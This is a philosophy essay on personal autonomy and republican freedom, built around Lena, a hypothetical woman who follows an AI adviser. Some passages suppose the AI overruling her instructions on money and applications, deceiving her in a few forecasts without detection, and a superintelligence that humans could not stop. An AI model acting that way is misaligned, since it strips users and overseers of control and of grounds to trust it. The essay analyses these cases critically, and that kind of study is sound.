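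Lena can therefore lose every argument and remain answerable. She does not have to give up an aim whenever she fails to defend it, and if she did, she would soon be unable to keep any. But she cannot disregard the AI either, because someone who has decided in advance that no objection will move her is no longer answerable. She can consider each objection separately from the outcome of the debate. If the AI says that she started each of her last three boats just after a quarrel with a friend, she can check the dates to see whether this is true. She should take that objection seriously even if she has good reason to ignore the debate's overall outcome.

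She also doesn't have to reach her conclusion while the AI is arguing with her. As Lee reports, Westlund allows people who feel threatened by a more articulate critic to reflect in private, so that being less skilled at arguing does not disempower them. This was meant to help people like Betty, but it suits Lena too. She can listen to the objection, close the conversation and think about it for a week.

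Losing constantly to the AI may still erode Lena's confidence. Westlund accepts that a severe lack of confidence in one's ability to answer could undermine autonomy, although unlike Benson she does not make a sense of one's own worth a separate condition. After a thousand lost arguments, Lena might assume her reasons are bad and stop offering them. She would then be less answerable than before, even though the AI had always questioned her fairly.

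### Can an AI hold anyone to account?

Whether the AI is really holding Lena to account depends partly on what it means to be responsible. In *Relations of Responsibility*, Gardner contrasts his own view with Antony Duff's. Duff thinks that to be responsible is to be answerable to some person or body with the standing to call one to account. Gardner thinks that responsibility is basically an ability to give an account of oneself, which Lena can exercise when the AI asks her a question, just as she can when she writes in a diary. If Duff is right, we need to know what entitles the AI to an answer.

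Westlund's conditions for a legitimate challenge raise the same problem, because they require it to be clear why Lena's choices matter to her critic. Her sister misses her, and the friend who pays for half the timber wants to know where his money goes. The AI has no such stake in whether she builds boats. Even if it cares about her welfare, she has not wronged it by refusing to explain herself. The provider has a stake, since it may earn more if she keeps talking to the AI, but it can hardly expect her to share that concern.

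An AI can still help Lena answer to people who do have standing. It could put her sister's complaint more clearly than her sister would, or ask what her neighbours think about varnish fumes. Westlund allows the critic to be imaginary, and an AI that voices other people's criticisms resembles a very well-informed imaginary one. Lena then owes her answer to her sister or her neighbours, not to the AI.

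*Moral and Criminal Responsibility* argues that when we hold a person answerable, we must be ready to listen to her answer and must consider her capacities at that time as well as when she acted. A judge who has already written the verdict is not listening to the defendant, even if he invites her to speak. Similarly, if the AI has a rebuttal ready for anything Lena might say, she has reason to wonder whether her answers make any difference. She could check whether it ever changes its advice because of a reason she gave, and whether it does so more often when the reason is good, since an AI that gave way to everything she said would not be listening either.

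### Does she need an equal?

Some philosophers think only an equal can hold someone to account in the way freedom requires. McQueen (2019), in *Recognition and social freedom*, argues that a person is free when others recognise her as a "discursive equal", someone who can give reasons for her actions and assess the reasons of others. He draws on Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who thought people come to see themselves as free when other rational beings summon them to act and to justify their choices. Fichte held that this recognition must be mutual.

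McQueen distinguishes two kinds of recognition by others that a person's freedom depends on. They must recognise her status as a free and rational person, which they fail to do when they treat a wife as her husband's property. They must also be able to recognise her reasons as appropriate for her, given her values, projects and character, even if they disagree with her. Someone who acts on severe delusions, or wildly out of character, is less free because others cannot recognise her reasons in this way.

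Discursive equals need not be equally good at arguing. McQueen takes the idea of discourse from Philip Pettit, who describes it as people taking turns to solve a common problem by considering relevant reasons. A patient and her surgeon can do this even though the surgeon knows far more about the operation, because each has to take account of what the other says. So Lena's weaker reasoning doesn't by itself prevent her from being the AI's equal in this sense. But McQueen's account also requires Lena to recognise the AI as a free and rational being, and few people would now say that it is one. If it isn't, its approval of her reasons cannot make her free, however good its judgment.

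Lena can get recognition from other people instead, but the AI could affect that too. Suppose her sister finds that the AI explains Lena's choices more clearly than Lena does, and starts asking it, instead of Lena, why she is building another boat. Lena's psychology hasn't changed, and she would gladly answer if anyone asked. But McQueen holds that two people with identical psychologies can differ in freedom because others recognise only one of them, so he would have to say that Lena has become less free.

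People might also dismiss what Lena says because they assume the AI wrote it. McQueen connects freedom with epistemic injustice, which includes giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. If Lena's friends answer every reason she offers with "that's the AI talking", they deny her the chance to answer for herself. The remark can be true, and Westlund begins from a similar thought about depression, but anyone who makes it should then listen to Lena's reply.

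McQueen's view has a problem that Westlund's mostly avoids. He builds on Robert Pippin's reading of Hegel, in which to be free is to give reasons that one's community can accept. O'Connor, in *The Neo-Hegelian Theory of Freedom and the Limits of Emancipation*, objects that this excludes reasoning that aims to break away from the community's settled norms. Suppose everyone Lena knows follows an AI's advice, and she decides to stop. Others find her reasons hardest to recognise when she acts most independently, because they cannot see why a sensible person would give up a 90% record.

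McQueen replies to a similar case, in which a woman resists a deeply patriarchal society that does not recognise her. He says that freedom comes in degrees, that some people will probably recognise her even if most do not, and that she may have other dimensions of freedom. He adds that she would be freer if more people recognised her, which is part of what she is fighting for. This is a reasonable description of her struggle, but it still implies that the first dissenter is less free than people who conform. On Westlund's account, she can be fully answerable as long as she is open to criticism, whether or not anyone accepts her reasons.

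### Is the account really neutral?

Benson shares much of Westlund's approach but denies that it is neutral about values. Someone who holds herself answerable applies a standard to herself, and people disagree about when anyone owes an explanation. Westlund also limits which challenges are legitimate, and no one can set such limits without taking a view on what people may ask of one another. Families may disagree, for example, about whether adult children must explain their careers to their parents.

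Westlund replies that people must be answerable but do not have to believe in answerability. Lena may think that nobody should ever have to justify a hobby. She is still answerable for that opinion if she will discuss it when someone challenges it. Westlund compares this with theories that require reflective endorsement, which do not require anyone to endorse the theory itself. She adds that the rules for legitimate challenges are open to debate.

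This reply shows that Westlund does not require anyone to hold liberal values, but Benson is right that her account is not entirely neutral, because we have to decide whether Betty's doctors were entitled to an answer before we can conclude anything from her silence. Westlund comes to doubt that a sharp line separates formal accounts of autonomy from weakly substantive ones like Benson's, and thinks this may not be a problem. She mainly wants to distinguish both from theories that prescribe how an autonomous person should live. This is enough for Lena's case, since nothing in the account favours boats over the cello.

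### Freedom without giving reasons

Other critics doubt that freedom has much to do with giving reasons. O'Connor (2020), in *Freedom from Autonomy*, argues that philosophers in the Kantian tradition have modelled autonomy on something like a legal hearing. He objects that several conceptions of autonomy do without accountability and would be worse with it. He also argues that these philosophers cannot show that giving reasons for one's beliefs and actions makes one freer, and that accountability gives no weight to each person's own outlook because it is meant to produce social convergence.

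Lena's case illustrates these criticisms. Suppose she loves the smell of cedar and the quiet of the workshop but can't say why they matter so much to her. If she felt she had to defend her life to others, she might drift towards aims that are easy to defend, such as teaching children to read. Living with a brilliant questioner would increase that pressure. She might come to want whatever she can defend in debate, and lose touch with pleasures she can't put into words.

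Westlund can answer part of this. "I love the smell" is an answer, and a critic who expects an argument is asking for the wrong kind of response. Lena also doesn't have to persuade anyone. McQueen likewise says that free people need only be able to justify themselves, not do so constantly. So O'Connor's worry about convergence applies more to McQueen than to Westlund, because McQueen wants others to recognise a person's reasons as appropriate.

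His second criticism is harder to answer. Lena may be no freer on a day when she explains her boats to five people than on a day when she works alone. Her freedom seems to depend on whether she could reconsider if someone gave her a reason to. A friend might tell her that the cedar comes from a forest that people are trying to save. If she cannot hear this as a reason to think again, then she does not control the hold that her love of cedar has on her. Answerability is valuable because it protects against this, even if she rarely has to explain herself.

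### Answerable, but in control?

A disposition to respond to criticism is hard to verify if nobody ever tests it. Stoljar asks whether Westlund would count someone as autonomous merely because she would respond to criticism, even if she has never had to. Westlund had faulted other theories for relying on what a person would do in hypothetical conditions, and her own seems to do the same. Stoljar also doubts that the disposition would develop without education, open debate and exposure to different points of view.

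Westlund accepts the first consequence. She thinks it matters whether a person would rethink her values if someone challenged them, even if nobody ever challenges them. This is plausible, and it helps Lena if her AI has mostly agreed with her, as ChatGPT did with the people who discussed their donations in the experiment by Maier and colleagues. But Stoljar's second point is more worrying in her case, because someone who has heard only agreement for six years may sincerely believe that she is open to criticism and then discover that she is not when someone criticizes her.

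Stoljar goes further in the chapter *Answerability*, arguing that answerability may be sufficient for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. She begins with the agency dilemma: harsh circumstances seem to undermine people's autonomy, but saying so seems to erase their agency and disrespect their commitments. Westlund's account avoids the dilemma by counting women in such circumstances as autonomous if they can answer for themselves. Stoljar thinks there is no real dilemma, because we can deny that a person is autonomous without denying that she is an agent. She may still have an authentic perspective and be morally responsible for what she does.

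Suppose the AI orders Lena's timber, controls her money and arranges her week, and she cannot overrule it. She can explain better than anyone why she builds boats, and she takes every criticism seriously. If her toxic varnish makes her neighbour ill, he can rightly demand an explanation from her. But if her sister convinced her to stop building boats, the AI would keep ordering timber. Westlund could say that Lena still governs her commitments, even if she cannot carry them out. Stoljar would say that Lena is answerable for her life but does not control it.

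## Can circumstances remove autonomy from a contented person?

If Lena decided to stop building boats and the AI kept ordering timber, she would soon notice that she no longer controlled her life. But suppose she never decides to stop. She likes the boats and how the AI handles her money, and she never wants anything that it doesn't arrange. Marina Oshana thinks such a person can still lack autonomy, because autonomy depends partly on a person's situation, and being happy with a situation does not change it.

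### Actual power and authority

In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) objects to theories that define autonomy purely in terms of a person's psychology, such as Friedman's, Meyers's and Christman's. In an example from her 2006 book, which Khader recounts in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), two women have come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same mental processes, but one lives in a society that gives her no way out of the role. If autonomy were purely psychological, the two would be equally autonomous. Oshana can say that the woman who can leave is more autonomous.

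According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oshana thinks a person is autonomous when she has "de facto power and authority" over the choices and actions that matter to the direction of her life. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Oshana adds that neither a legal nor a moral right to run one's own affairs is enough. A wife may have a legal right to her wages but no actual power over them, because her husband keeps the money and no court will hear her complaint.

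In her book, Oshana sets out seven conditions:

- Epistemic competence: the person knows enough about herself and her surroundings to direct her life.
- Rationality: she can form sensible plans and act on them.
- Procedural independence: nobody has manipulated or coerced her into her values.
- Self-respect: she regards herself as someone whose aims matter.
- Control: she decides how she lives, and nobody else decides it for her.
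- Options: she can choose among different ways of living, and need or pressure does not dictate every choice.
- Secure social relations: other people's power over her has limits.

Her 1998 article divides security into four parts. A person must be able to defend herself against assault, or have others who can defend her. She needs the same protection against attempts to take away her civil and economic rights. She must not have to take responsibility for other people's needs and failings, unless her role makes this reasonable. She must also be able to pursue goals that differ from those of people with authority over her, without risking reprisals severe enough to deter her.

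Competence, rationality and self-respect are facts about a person's mind, and they cannot make up for a lack of control, options or security. Unlike strong substantive theorists, Oshana does not rule out aims because of their content. A person can value a subordinate role and still be autonomous if she keeps practical control of her life.

### People who accept having no control

One of Oshana's examples is a feudal serf who lives under his lord's protection. The lord controls the serf's everyday affairs, so on her account the serf lacks autonomy even if he is content.

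Oshana's most disputed example is a woman in Afghanistan before 2001 who willingly accepts the role that the Taliban assign to women. As Herr explains in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Oshana allows that this woman may reflect critically and have adequate self-esteem. The woman believes that the Quran requires her subservience, and she finds a sense of purpose in it. But she cannot support herself, have legal custody of her children or travel alone, and any show of independence would bring swift and harsh punishment. Oshana grants that the woman's original decision to accept this life may have been autonomous, but denies that the woman is autonomous in living it.

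Suppose a man leaves prison after thirty years and wants to go back because he had friends there and knew what each day would bring. He may have thought carefully about this, and he may be right that he would be happier inside. But guards would decide when he ate, where he slept and whom he saw, so on Oshana's account he would not be autonomous there. He may not be autonomous outside either, if nobody will employ him or rent him a room. Oshana's account therefore does not imply that officials could make him autonomous just by refusing to take him back.

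Endorsement does not settle these cases because it does not change who decides. If the serf wanted to leave the manor next spring, his lord could still stop him. Oshana makes a similar point about Shakila, an Afghan girl whose story she takes from the *New York Times*. When Shakila was eight, another family enslaved her for a year as compensation for her uncle running off with a local leader's wife. Oshana thinks it would have made no practical difference if Shakila had been older and had agreed.

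A critic could answer that a contented person loses nothing by lacking a power she would never use. She may lose no happiness, but it is less plausible that she loses no self-government, since someone who governs something can usually change it. The critic also assumes that she will stay content, and no one can be sure of that.

Herr objects instead that Oshana's example of a woman under Taliban rule is largely a product of Western feminists' imagination. She cites Elaheh Rostami-Povey, who argues that the overwhelming majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban's rules, openly or subtly. The few who identified with the ideology had higher status and enforced the rules on other women, so a real supporter may have had more power than Oshana's example suggests. Herr is right that the example is a poor guide to Afghan women, but Oshana's argument requires only that a woman could accept such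 rules and have no power to escape them.

### What Lena controls

If Lena's AI only gave advice, she would pay her own bills, plan her own week and decide which courses and workshop leases to apply for. If she ignored the advice, the worst the AI could do is argue.

But suppose the adviser also manages her money, her schedule and her applications, and follows its own forecasts when they conflict with her instructions. If she wanted to take these tasks back, the bank and the provider would need four months to restore her access, and she would probably lose her workshop in the meantime. She is equally happy in both versions.

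| Condition | The AI only talks | The AI also manages her affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic competence | Met | In doubt if she no longer knows what it has spent or signed |
| Rationality | Met | Met |
| Procedural independence | Met, unless it has manipulated her standards | In doubt, because she has a reason to avoid disagreeing with it |
| Self-respect | Met, if she defers only because it forecasts well | Met, on the same condition |
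| Control | Met | Not met |
| Options | Met | Not met for anything that needs money, time or an application |
| Security against assault | Met | Met |
| Security of civil and economic rights | Met | Not met, unless someone can restore her money quickly |
| No unreasonable responsibility for others | Met | Met |
| Freedom to pursue goals that differ from an authority's | Met | Not met in practice |

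Lena fails the condition on options even though there are as many courses and boatyards as before, because she cannot get a place at a boatbuilding school if the AI won't apply for one. Whether she meets the condition on differing goals is less certain. The AI would not punish her for wanting something else, but she would face four months without access to her money, which could deter her as effectively as a reprisal. Lena meets Oshana's condition if it is read literally, because it concerns reprisals, but its purpose is to protect people from this kind of pressure.

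Lena fails the control condition because the AI can overrule her and she cannot easily dismiss it. Having the AI act for her does not by itself take away her control. Someone with a good secretary and a good accountant usually has more power over her affairs, since they carry out what she decides. Lena would meet the condition if the AI did whatever she told it and she could take her accounts back in an afternoon.

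When the AI only talks, Lena's good result is slightly less secure than it looks in the table. Herr reports Oshana's view that an autonomous person must not be disposed to put obstacles in her own way. Lena's plan to follow every suggestion might count as such an obstacle. But as long as she can drop the plan whenever she likes, it is a much weaker obstacle than a lock on her bank account.

### Does the account assume an ideal of equality?

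Christman thinks that accounts like Oshana's rely on an ideal of how people ought to live. As Khader presents his argument, these theorists start from a picture of the autonomous life and then work out which options it requires, so they discount the choices of people who want a different kind of life. They seem to picture people living as equals, an ideal that a woman who believes in a religious hierarchy may reject.

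In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) accepts that Oshana's account is perfectionist, meaning it relies on a view about what makes a life good, but he argues that its perfectionism is too "thin" to be a concern. Oshana also grants that not everyone values an autonomous life. A nun could therefore agree that her superiors run her life and still think this life is the best one for her.

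Lena's case depends less on an ideal of equality than the nun's does. None of Oshana's conditions requires Lena to be the AI's equal, and she could have complete control of her affairs even if the AI remained a much better judge. Oshana still needs a value judgment to decide which affairs are significant. Her examples are choosing a partner, deciding whether to start a family and pursuing a career. Lena may care more about the curve of a hull than about any of these. But she needs money and time to build hulls, so losing control of either would matter on almost any view of what is worth doing.

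Meyers objects for a different reason. She thinks people can govern themselves by resisting their circumstances, and she distinguishes autonomy that a person achieves from autonomy that happens to a person. According to Khader, Meyers regards a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana regards the same person as having diminished autonomy. People who resist may discover what they value by fighting for it, and they need imagination and tenacity that more comfortable people never develop.

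Oshana discusses such a person, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, in Veltman and Piper's volume. Hirsi Ali left her Somali family at 22 and sought asylum in the Netherlands because she feared that others would always make her decisions for her. Oshana describes her as determined to assert her autonomy against great resistance, but also asks what a person loses when she can run her own life only through constant struggle. Hirsi Ali later lived under armed guard after receiving death threats.

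If Lena spent a year recovering her accounts, she might use more of the skills Meyers describes than she ever needed for a boat. She would be admirable, and her decision to fight would be her own. But she would be fighting for power over her life, and if we called her fully autonomous throughout, we would leave out what she was trying to win. Meyers is right that autonomy is partly an accomplishment, but people can be very good at it and still lack something that better circumstances would give them, as Oshana argues.

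### Does it disrespect people who accept their situation?

Westlund thinks it is a mistake to assume that subordination in itself undermines the self-government of a woman who freely accepts it. She would count the woman under Taliban rule as autonomous if that woman held herself answerable for accepting her role. The political philosopher Uma Narayan similarly objects when Western feminists treat women elsewhere as prisoners or "dupes" of patriarchy.

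Narayan's own example is a community of Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that these practices limit their education and movement, but they accept the trade-off because they also value the modesty and standing that seclusion and veiling signify. Khader adds that they depend on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity.

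Oshana replies that neither Westlund nor Narayan would say that Shakila, a child taken by force, was autonomous, so they must also care about actual power. This reply is weak because Westlund can deny that Shakila was autonomous on the grounds that she was a coerced child, without giving any weight to the social conditions of adults who accept their lives.

Oshana can give a better answer. Saying that a Pirzadi woman cannot move about freely repeats what she says herself and implies nothing about her intelligence or self-respect. A theorist who finds a defect in her reflection makes a more personal criticism. Likewise, Lena might feel insulted if her sister said that six years of advice had damaged her mind, but she need not feel insulted if her sister told her that she couldn't get at her own money.

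### Who may overrule her?

Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, argues that no account that makes autonomy depend on standing in certain social relations, as Oshana's does, can identify who should be protected from hard paternalism. Hard paternalism means overriding or heavily penalising a person's choice for her own good. Holroyd's argument applies whichever social relations an account requires, so it is broader than Christman's complaint about equality.

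Suppose an enslaved woman of sound judgment refuses an operation. If autonomy protects people from hard paternalism, and slavery has removed her autonomy, then she has no protection from a doctor who wants to operate anyway. But she understands the operation as well as a free woman would. She has already been wronged by being enslaved, and under this theory she also seems to lose her defence against another wrong.

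Defenders of such accounts can say that something other than autonomy protects her from paternalism. Khader reports that Mackenzie appeals to rationality, Stoljar to harm, and Oshana, at some points, to freedom from interference. Khader answers that liberals usually oppose interference because it stops people from living autonomously, so these replies still depend on the value of autonomy. She also quotes Oshana as accepting that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

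Humphries thinks that defenders of relational accounts like Oshana's must oppose paternalism, because it requires the kind of power over others that they condemn. This reasoning applies to the enslaved woman, since a doctor who operated against her will would be one more person controlling her. It does not cover an intervention that would increase a person's own power even though she does not want it. If contented Lena refused to take back her accounts, a court could force her to, and she might then be more autonomous by Oshana's conditions.

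### Khader's case against socially constitutive autonomy

Khader argues that feminists should reject every account that makes good social conditions part of autonomy. She asks whether such accounts can describe a character worth having and limit paternalism, two things feminists want from the concept of autonomy. She does not rely on intuitions about particular women, because feminists disagree about those.

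She tests them on Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who has to straighten her hair, dress expensively and seem agreeable for colleagues to regard her as competent. Doing so helps her career but reinforces the expectations that burden her. Refusing would oppose them but put her at a disadvantage.

If autonomy means using whatever opportunities lead to success in Lydia's society, then an autonomous person would comply with its norms. If it means living as an equal, as in Oshana's account, then Lydia should act as though there were no penalties for refusing. That would hurt her and probably would not change the norms, which usually takes collective action. A theorist can avoid both recommendations by saying only that Lydia should have better opportunities, but that gives her no guidance about how to act.

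The advice would be equally bad for Lena. If she acted as though she controlled her money, she might promise a friend half the price of a mooring and then be unable to pay. Oshana can reply that she is identifying what is wrong with Lena's situation, not advising Lena on how to behave in it. This reply seems right, but accepting it means granting Khader's point that such an account cannot serve as an ideal of character.

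Khader argues that these accounts can lead to paternalism in three ways. First, they imply that oppressed people are less autonomous than the people who dominate them, because the oppressed lack the required conditions by definition. This seems to support letting the dominant group decide for them. Second, the accounts imply that coercion can increase autonomy if it creates opportunities. Third, they can make it harder to see what people lose. If the authorities banned the beauty practices Lydia had come to enjoy, her new opportunities would seem to make up for losing something she cared about.

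Oshana objects that oppressive conditions, not definitions, reduce people's autonomy. Khader answers that when several definitions are reasonable, we should consider how people will use the one we choose. Khader's worry applies to Lena. If Lena complained about how the AI managed her affairs, the provider could say that her complaint carried less weight because she wasn't autonomous, and the arrangement that took away her control would then weaken her claim to get it back.

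Mackenzie's three dimensions of autonomy offer a solution. Lena could lack self-determination, because she does not control her affairs, and still have the self-governance that entitles her to complain. Khader objects that this works only if self-governance takes priority in decisions about whether to intervene, which she thinks would be arbitrary. But one reason to give it priority is that a person needs judgment to make her own decisions, and losing access to her bank account does not remove that judgment. Khader thinks giving self-governance priority would amount to admitting that it is the core of autonomy. Mackenzie could admit this for questions about paternalism and still say that other dimensions matter more for other purposes.

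Khader also doubts that we gain anything by calling opportunities part of autonomy, when we can already say that people lack opportunities. She imagines a girl who goes to the wrong room and ends up in an advanced maths class that sexism would have kept her out of. It seems odd to say that the girl exercised autonomy by mistake. Oshana could agree that she exercised no autonomy and still hold that open classes would give her more power over her education.

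If we said only that Lena lacked opportunities, we would miss that somebody or something else was making her decisions. Oshana's use of "autonomy" captures this. But Khader gives a good reason to be specific. It is safer to say that Lena does not control her money, schedule and applications than to say that she is not autonomous. The specific statement also suggests a remedy: give her the power to take back control and let her decide whether to use it.

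Khader thinks theorists who offer only opportunities are inconsistent, because some opportunities require coercion. For example, people may only be able to live free from rubella if vaccination is compulsory. Lena's problem is easier to solve because the provider could give her a quick way to recover her accounts without making anyone use it. If she is happy with the AI's management, she can leave everything as it is.

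### Everyone depends on institutions

Lena also relies on a bank, an electricity company and courts that she doesn't control. If such dependence were enough to remove autonomy, nobody would have any. Oshana accepts that even fortunate adults are insecure in some ways. In Veltman and Piper's volume, she proposes three questions to separate real threats from ordinary dependence: whether a significant part of the person's life is at risk, how hard the person would have to work to challenge the threat, and what the person would have to sacrifice in the effort.

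Oshana applies the test to low-wage workers such as hotel maids, waitresses and nursing home aides. A maid who is one pay packet from homelessness may be unable to refuse an employer's unreasonable demand. A tenured professor also depends on an employer, but she can object to a demand and still pay the rent.

Lena's bank holds all her money, but it must pay out when she tells it to, and a court would enforce this. If her electricity company treats her badly, she can switch to another by filling in a form. Her dependence on the AI that manages her affairs is much worse by the same test, because the AI decides how she spends her years and she would risk her workshop by challenging it. The test therefore does not treat all dependence as equally bad, although it gives no exact point at which a person has too much to lose.

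Lena's autonomy may also depend on where her income comes from. She lives where paid work is optional, so she presumably relies on income she does not earn. Oshana takes from Meyers the idea that people need some economic self-sufficiency, or others may "gain control over them through their needs". If an official could stop Lena's payments whenever she displeased him, her autonomy would be at risk even if the AI did nothing but talk. If the law guaranteed the payments and courts enforced it, she would be more secure than most people who work for a living.

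Humphries accepts that, on accounts like Oshana's, many people are less autonomous than we usually think. He considers this a problem with the world, not the theory. That is a fair reply about the maid, who does lack power. It would be a bad reply if people had to qualify as autonomous before being allowed to run their own lives, because the maid would then lose that right along with her security. Oshana's conditions work better as a measure of how much power people have than as a test of who may make their own decisions.

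Lena would do well on that measure if the provider let her recover everything in an afternoon and made the AI follow her instructions. But the provider could withdraw both concessions the next morning without asking her. Oshana says practical control requires the absence of domination. If having power over someone can be domination even when the power is unused, as Philip Pettit holds, Lena would still lack something autonomy requires, however well the AI served her.

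## Does a benevolent adviser still dominate her?

Pettit is today's leading defender of a republican theory of freedom, named after the Roman republic. On this theory, a person is unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, even if he never uses it. An adviser that served Lena perfectly could therefore still make her unfree, and so could the company that runs it.

### The kindly master

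The Romans thought a slave was unfree even if his master was gentle and let him do almost anything, because he still had a master. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit adds that the master in this example is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. *Just freedom*, Prospect's review of one of Pettit's books, recounts a later example from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald denies his wife Nora nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices, but he has so much power over her that Pettit does not think she is free.

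Isaiah Berlin pictured a person's options as doors. She is free in a choice if nobody has closed any of the doors, including those she does not want to use. If only the doors she wanted to use counted, a prisoner could free himself just by coming to like prison. Pettit (2024) agrees in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, but argues that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper could shut them whenever he liked. Someone who walks past him gets through only because he lets her. So neither Lena's contentment nor the AI's good behaviour shows that she is free.

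Pettit's best-known definition, which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes, has three parts. One party dominates another to the extent that:

- it has the capacity to interfere;
- it could do so arbitrarily;
- the interference would affect certain choices that the other person is in a position to make.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other person's interests as she sees them. Pettit now usually says "uncontrolled" instead, because "arbitrary" can suggest that the power is merely unreasonable. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, communicating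 with others and moving home.

Governments interfere all the time, so Pettit uses a test of contestability to distinguish law from domination. On this test, interference is not arbitrary if people can effectively contest it when it doesn't reflect their interests or ideas. If the council orders Lena to move her boat shed, she can appeal to a tribunal that has the power to cancel the order. A slave can plead with his master, but no one has the power to overrule the master.

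Pettit also offers an eyeball test. People are free in relation to one another if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of a power to interfere. The test concerns reasons, not feelings, so a slave who fears nothing still fails it, and a timid citizen passes even if he trembles before a harmless neighbour. A person can be dominated without knowing it and may learn only years later that someone had power over her. But the dominating party must know about its power, because it cannot use means it doesn't know it has.

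### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control and we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking, hope to make it friendly. Sparrow thinks that even if they succeeded, we would only be the pets of kind owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

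1. Freedom is worth wanting.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them, so we have reason not to want any such thing.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the next two come from Pettit's theory. Sparrow mostly defends the fourth, which people might dispute by suggesting that a friendly AI would interfere only for our good. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, since his subjects could not resist if he changed his mind.

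Sparrow sees some merit in the suggestion that the AI might ask us what we wanted and then do it, and he accepts that AI can often be a tool for people's own goals. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if they reject the justification, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt.

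Sparrow argues that even if engineers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us, we would remain subject to its will as long as it could harm us if it wanted to. Only an AI that could not act against our interests would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He also doubts that something with such fixed limits on its desires would be an agent. If its fixed idea of our interests were wrong, it would keep acting on the mistake.

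Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nobody could stop such an AI, because without that assumption the fourth premise is only a claim about badly supervised AI.

### Would God dominate us too?

Luck points out that we could replace "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" throughout Sparrow's argument. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could stop him. Anyone who accepts the argument would then seem committed to hoping that God does not exist. This will surprise people who would welcome a perfectly good God, whether or not they believe in one.

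Luck looks for a difference between God and a superintelligence that would excuse them. God's perfect goodness only makes his interference benevolent, and Pettit counts benevolent interference that people cannot control as domination. God might consult us before acting, but we couldn't remove him if he ignored us. We could hardly look him in the eye as equals either, since he would exceed us by even more than a superintelligence would.

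The remaining possible difference concerns agency. God, on the conception Luck uses, cannot have immoral or irrational desires. Few people conclude from this that God is not an agent, just as we still consider someone an agent if she is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun. So an AI that could not want to be unfriendly might be an agent too, which somewhat weakens Sparrow's doubt about hardwired friendliness.

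Since he finds no relevant difference, Luck gives up the first premise. He thinks we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone could still stop us for the right reasons. In support, he describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity become rich and decadent. Humans then decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other it can, and it stops them. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

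Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably have some power to interfere arbitrarily with their children, because removing it would deprive the children of intimacy and adequate care. She thinks we should minimize this power but not abolish it.

These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, but not that it leaves people free, and Luck does not say that it does. They also give little support for power over Lena's own life. The AI in the second future protects the aliens from humanity, but Lena's boats don't endanger anyone. Parents have power over children who cannot yet look after themselves, and Luck agrees that most adults can. We could therefore want an AI that can stop a massacre and still object to one that can stop Lena from taking up the cello.

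Luck also says that only the right kind of agent should have such power, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. The difference between God and AI matters for Lena here, because a perfectly good God stays good, whereas a company could make her adviser less benevolent by updating it.

### Persuading and interfering

Lena's adviser differs from the AI that Sparrow imagines. It is a better judge than she is, but if it only talks, she can end the conversation and go to the boatyard. It influences her by giving her reasons, and on Pettit's account, giving someone honest reasons does not interfere with their choice. In the following examples, which show where persuasion ends, Lena is thinking of giving up boats for the cello.

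| What the AI does | What happens to the cello option | Interference? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her its honest reasons for staying with boats | Nothing | No |
| Offers to plan her next hull if she stays with boats | Nothing, since she can refuse the offer | No |
| Falsely tells her that no cello teacher has a place | It misrepresents the option | Yes |
| Turns cold towards her whenever she practises | It replaces the option with a costlier one, if she minds | Yes |
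| Spends the money she has saved for a cello | It removes the option | Yes |

So an adviser that only talks could still interfere by deceiving or manipulating her. Lena's AI does not lie to her, but a kindly master who never whips his slave still dominates him because he could. We therefore have to ask whether the AI could mislead Lena with impunity.

The AI could probably deceive her without being caught. Suppose that in two forecasts out of a hundred it deliberately told her the opposite of what it expected, and both turned out wrong as a result. Its record would fall from 90% to 88%, but a score based on a hundred forecasts typically varies by about three points through chance alone, so she could not tell that it had lied. Those two lies could be enough to change her life if they concerned important choices. If it falsely told her that she would tire of the cello, and she never tried it,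 the forecast would even count as a success.

One might object that this makes domination too common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Marilyn Friedman argues that on Pettit's view persuasive people dominate the gullible, because they could talk them out of their savings. Friedman would count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination. But then the kindly master would not dominate his slave, and that is the central case the republican view is meant to explain. Republicans can say instead that domination depends on whether someone could interfere without risking a penalty. A persuasive neighbour who cheats Lena may go to prison, and a doctor who lies to her may lose his licence. If nobody could detect or punish the AI's lies, then the AI, unlike them, could deceive her without that risk.

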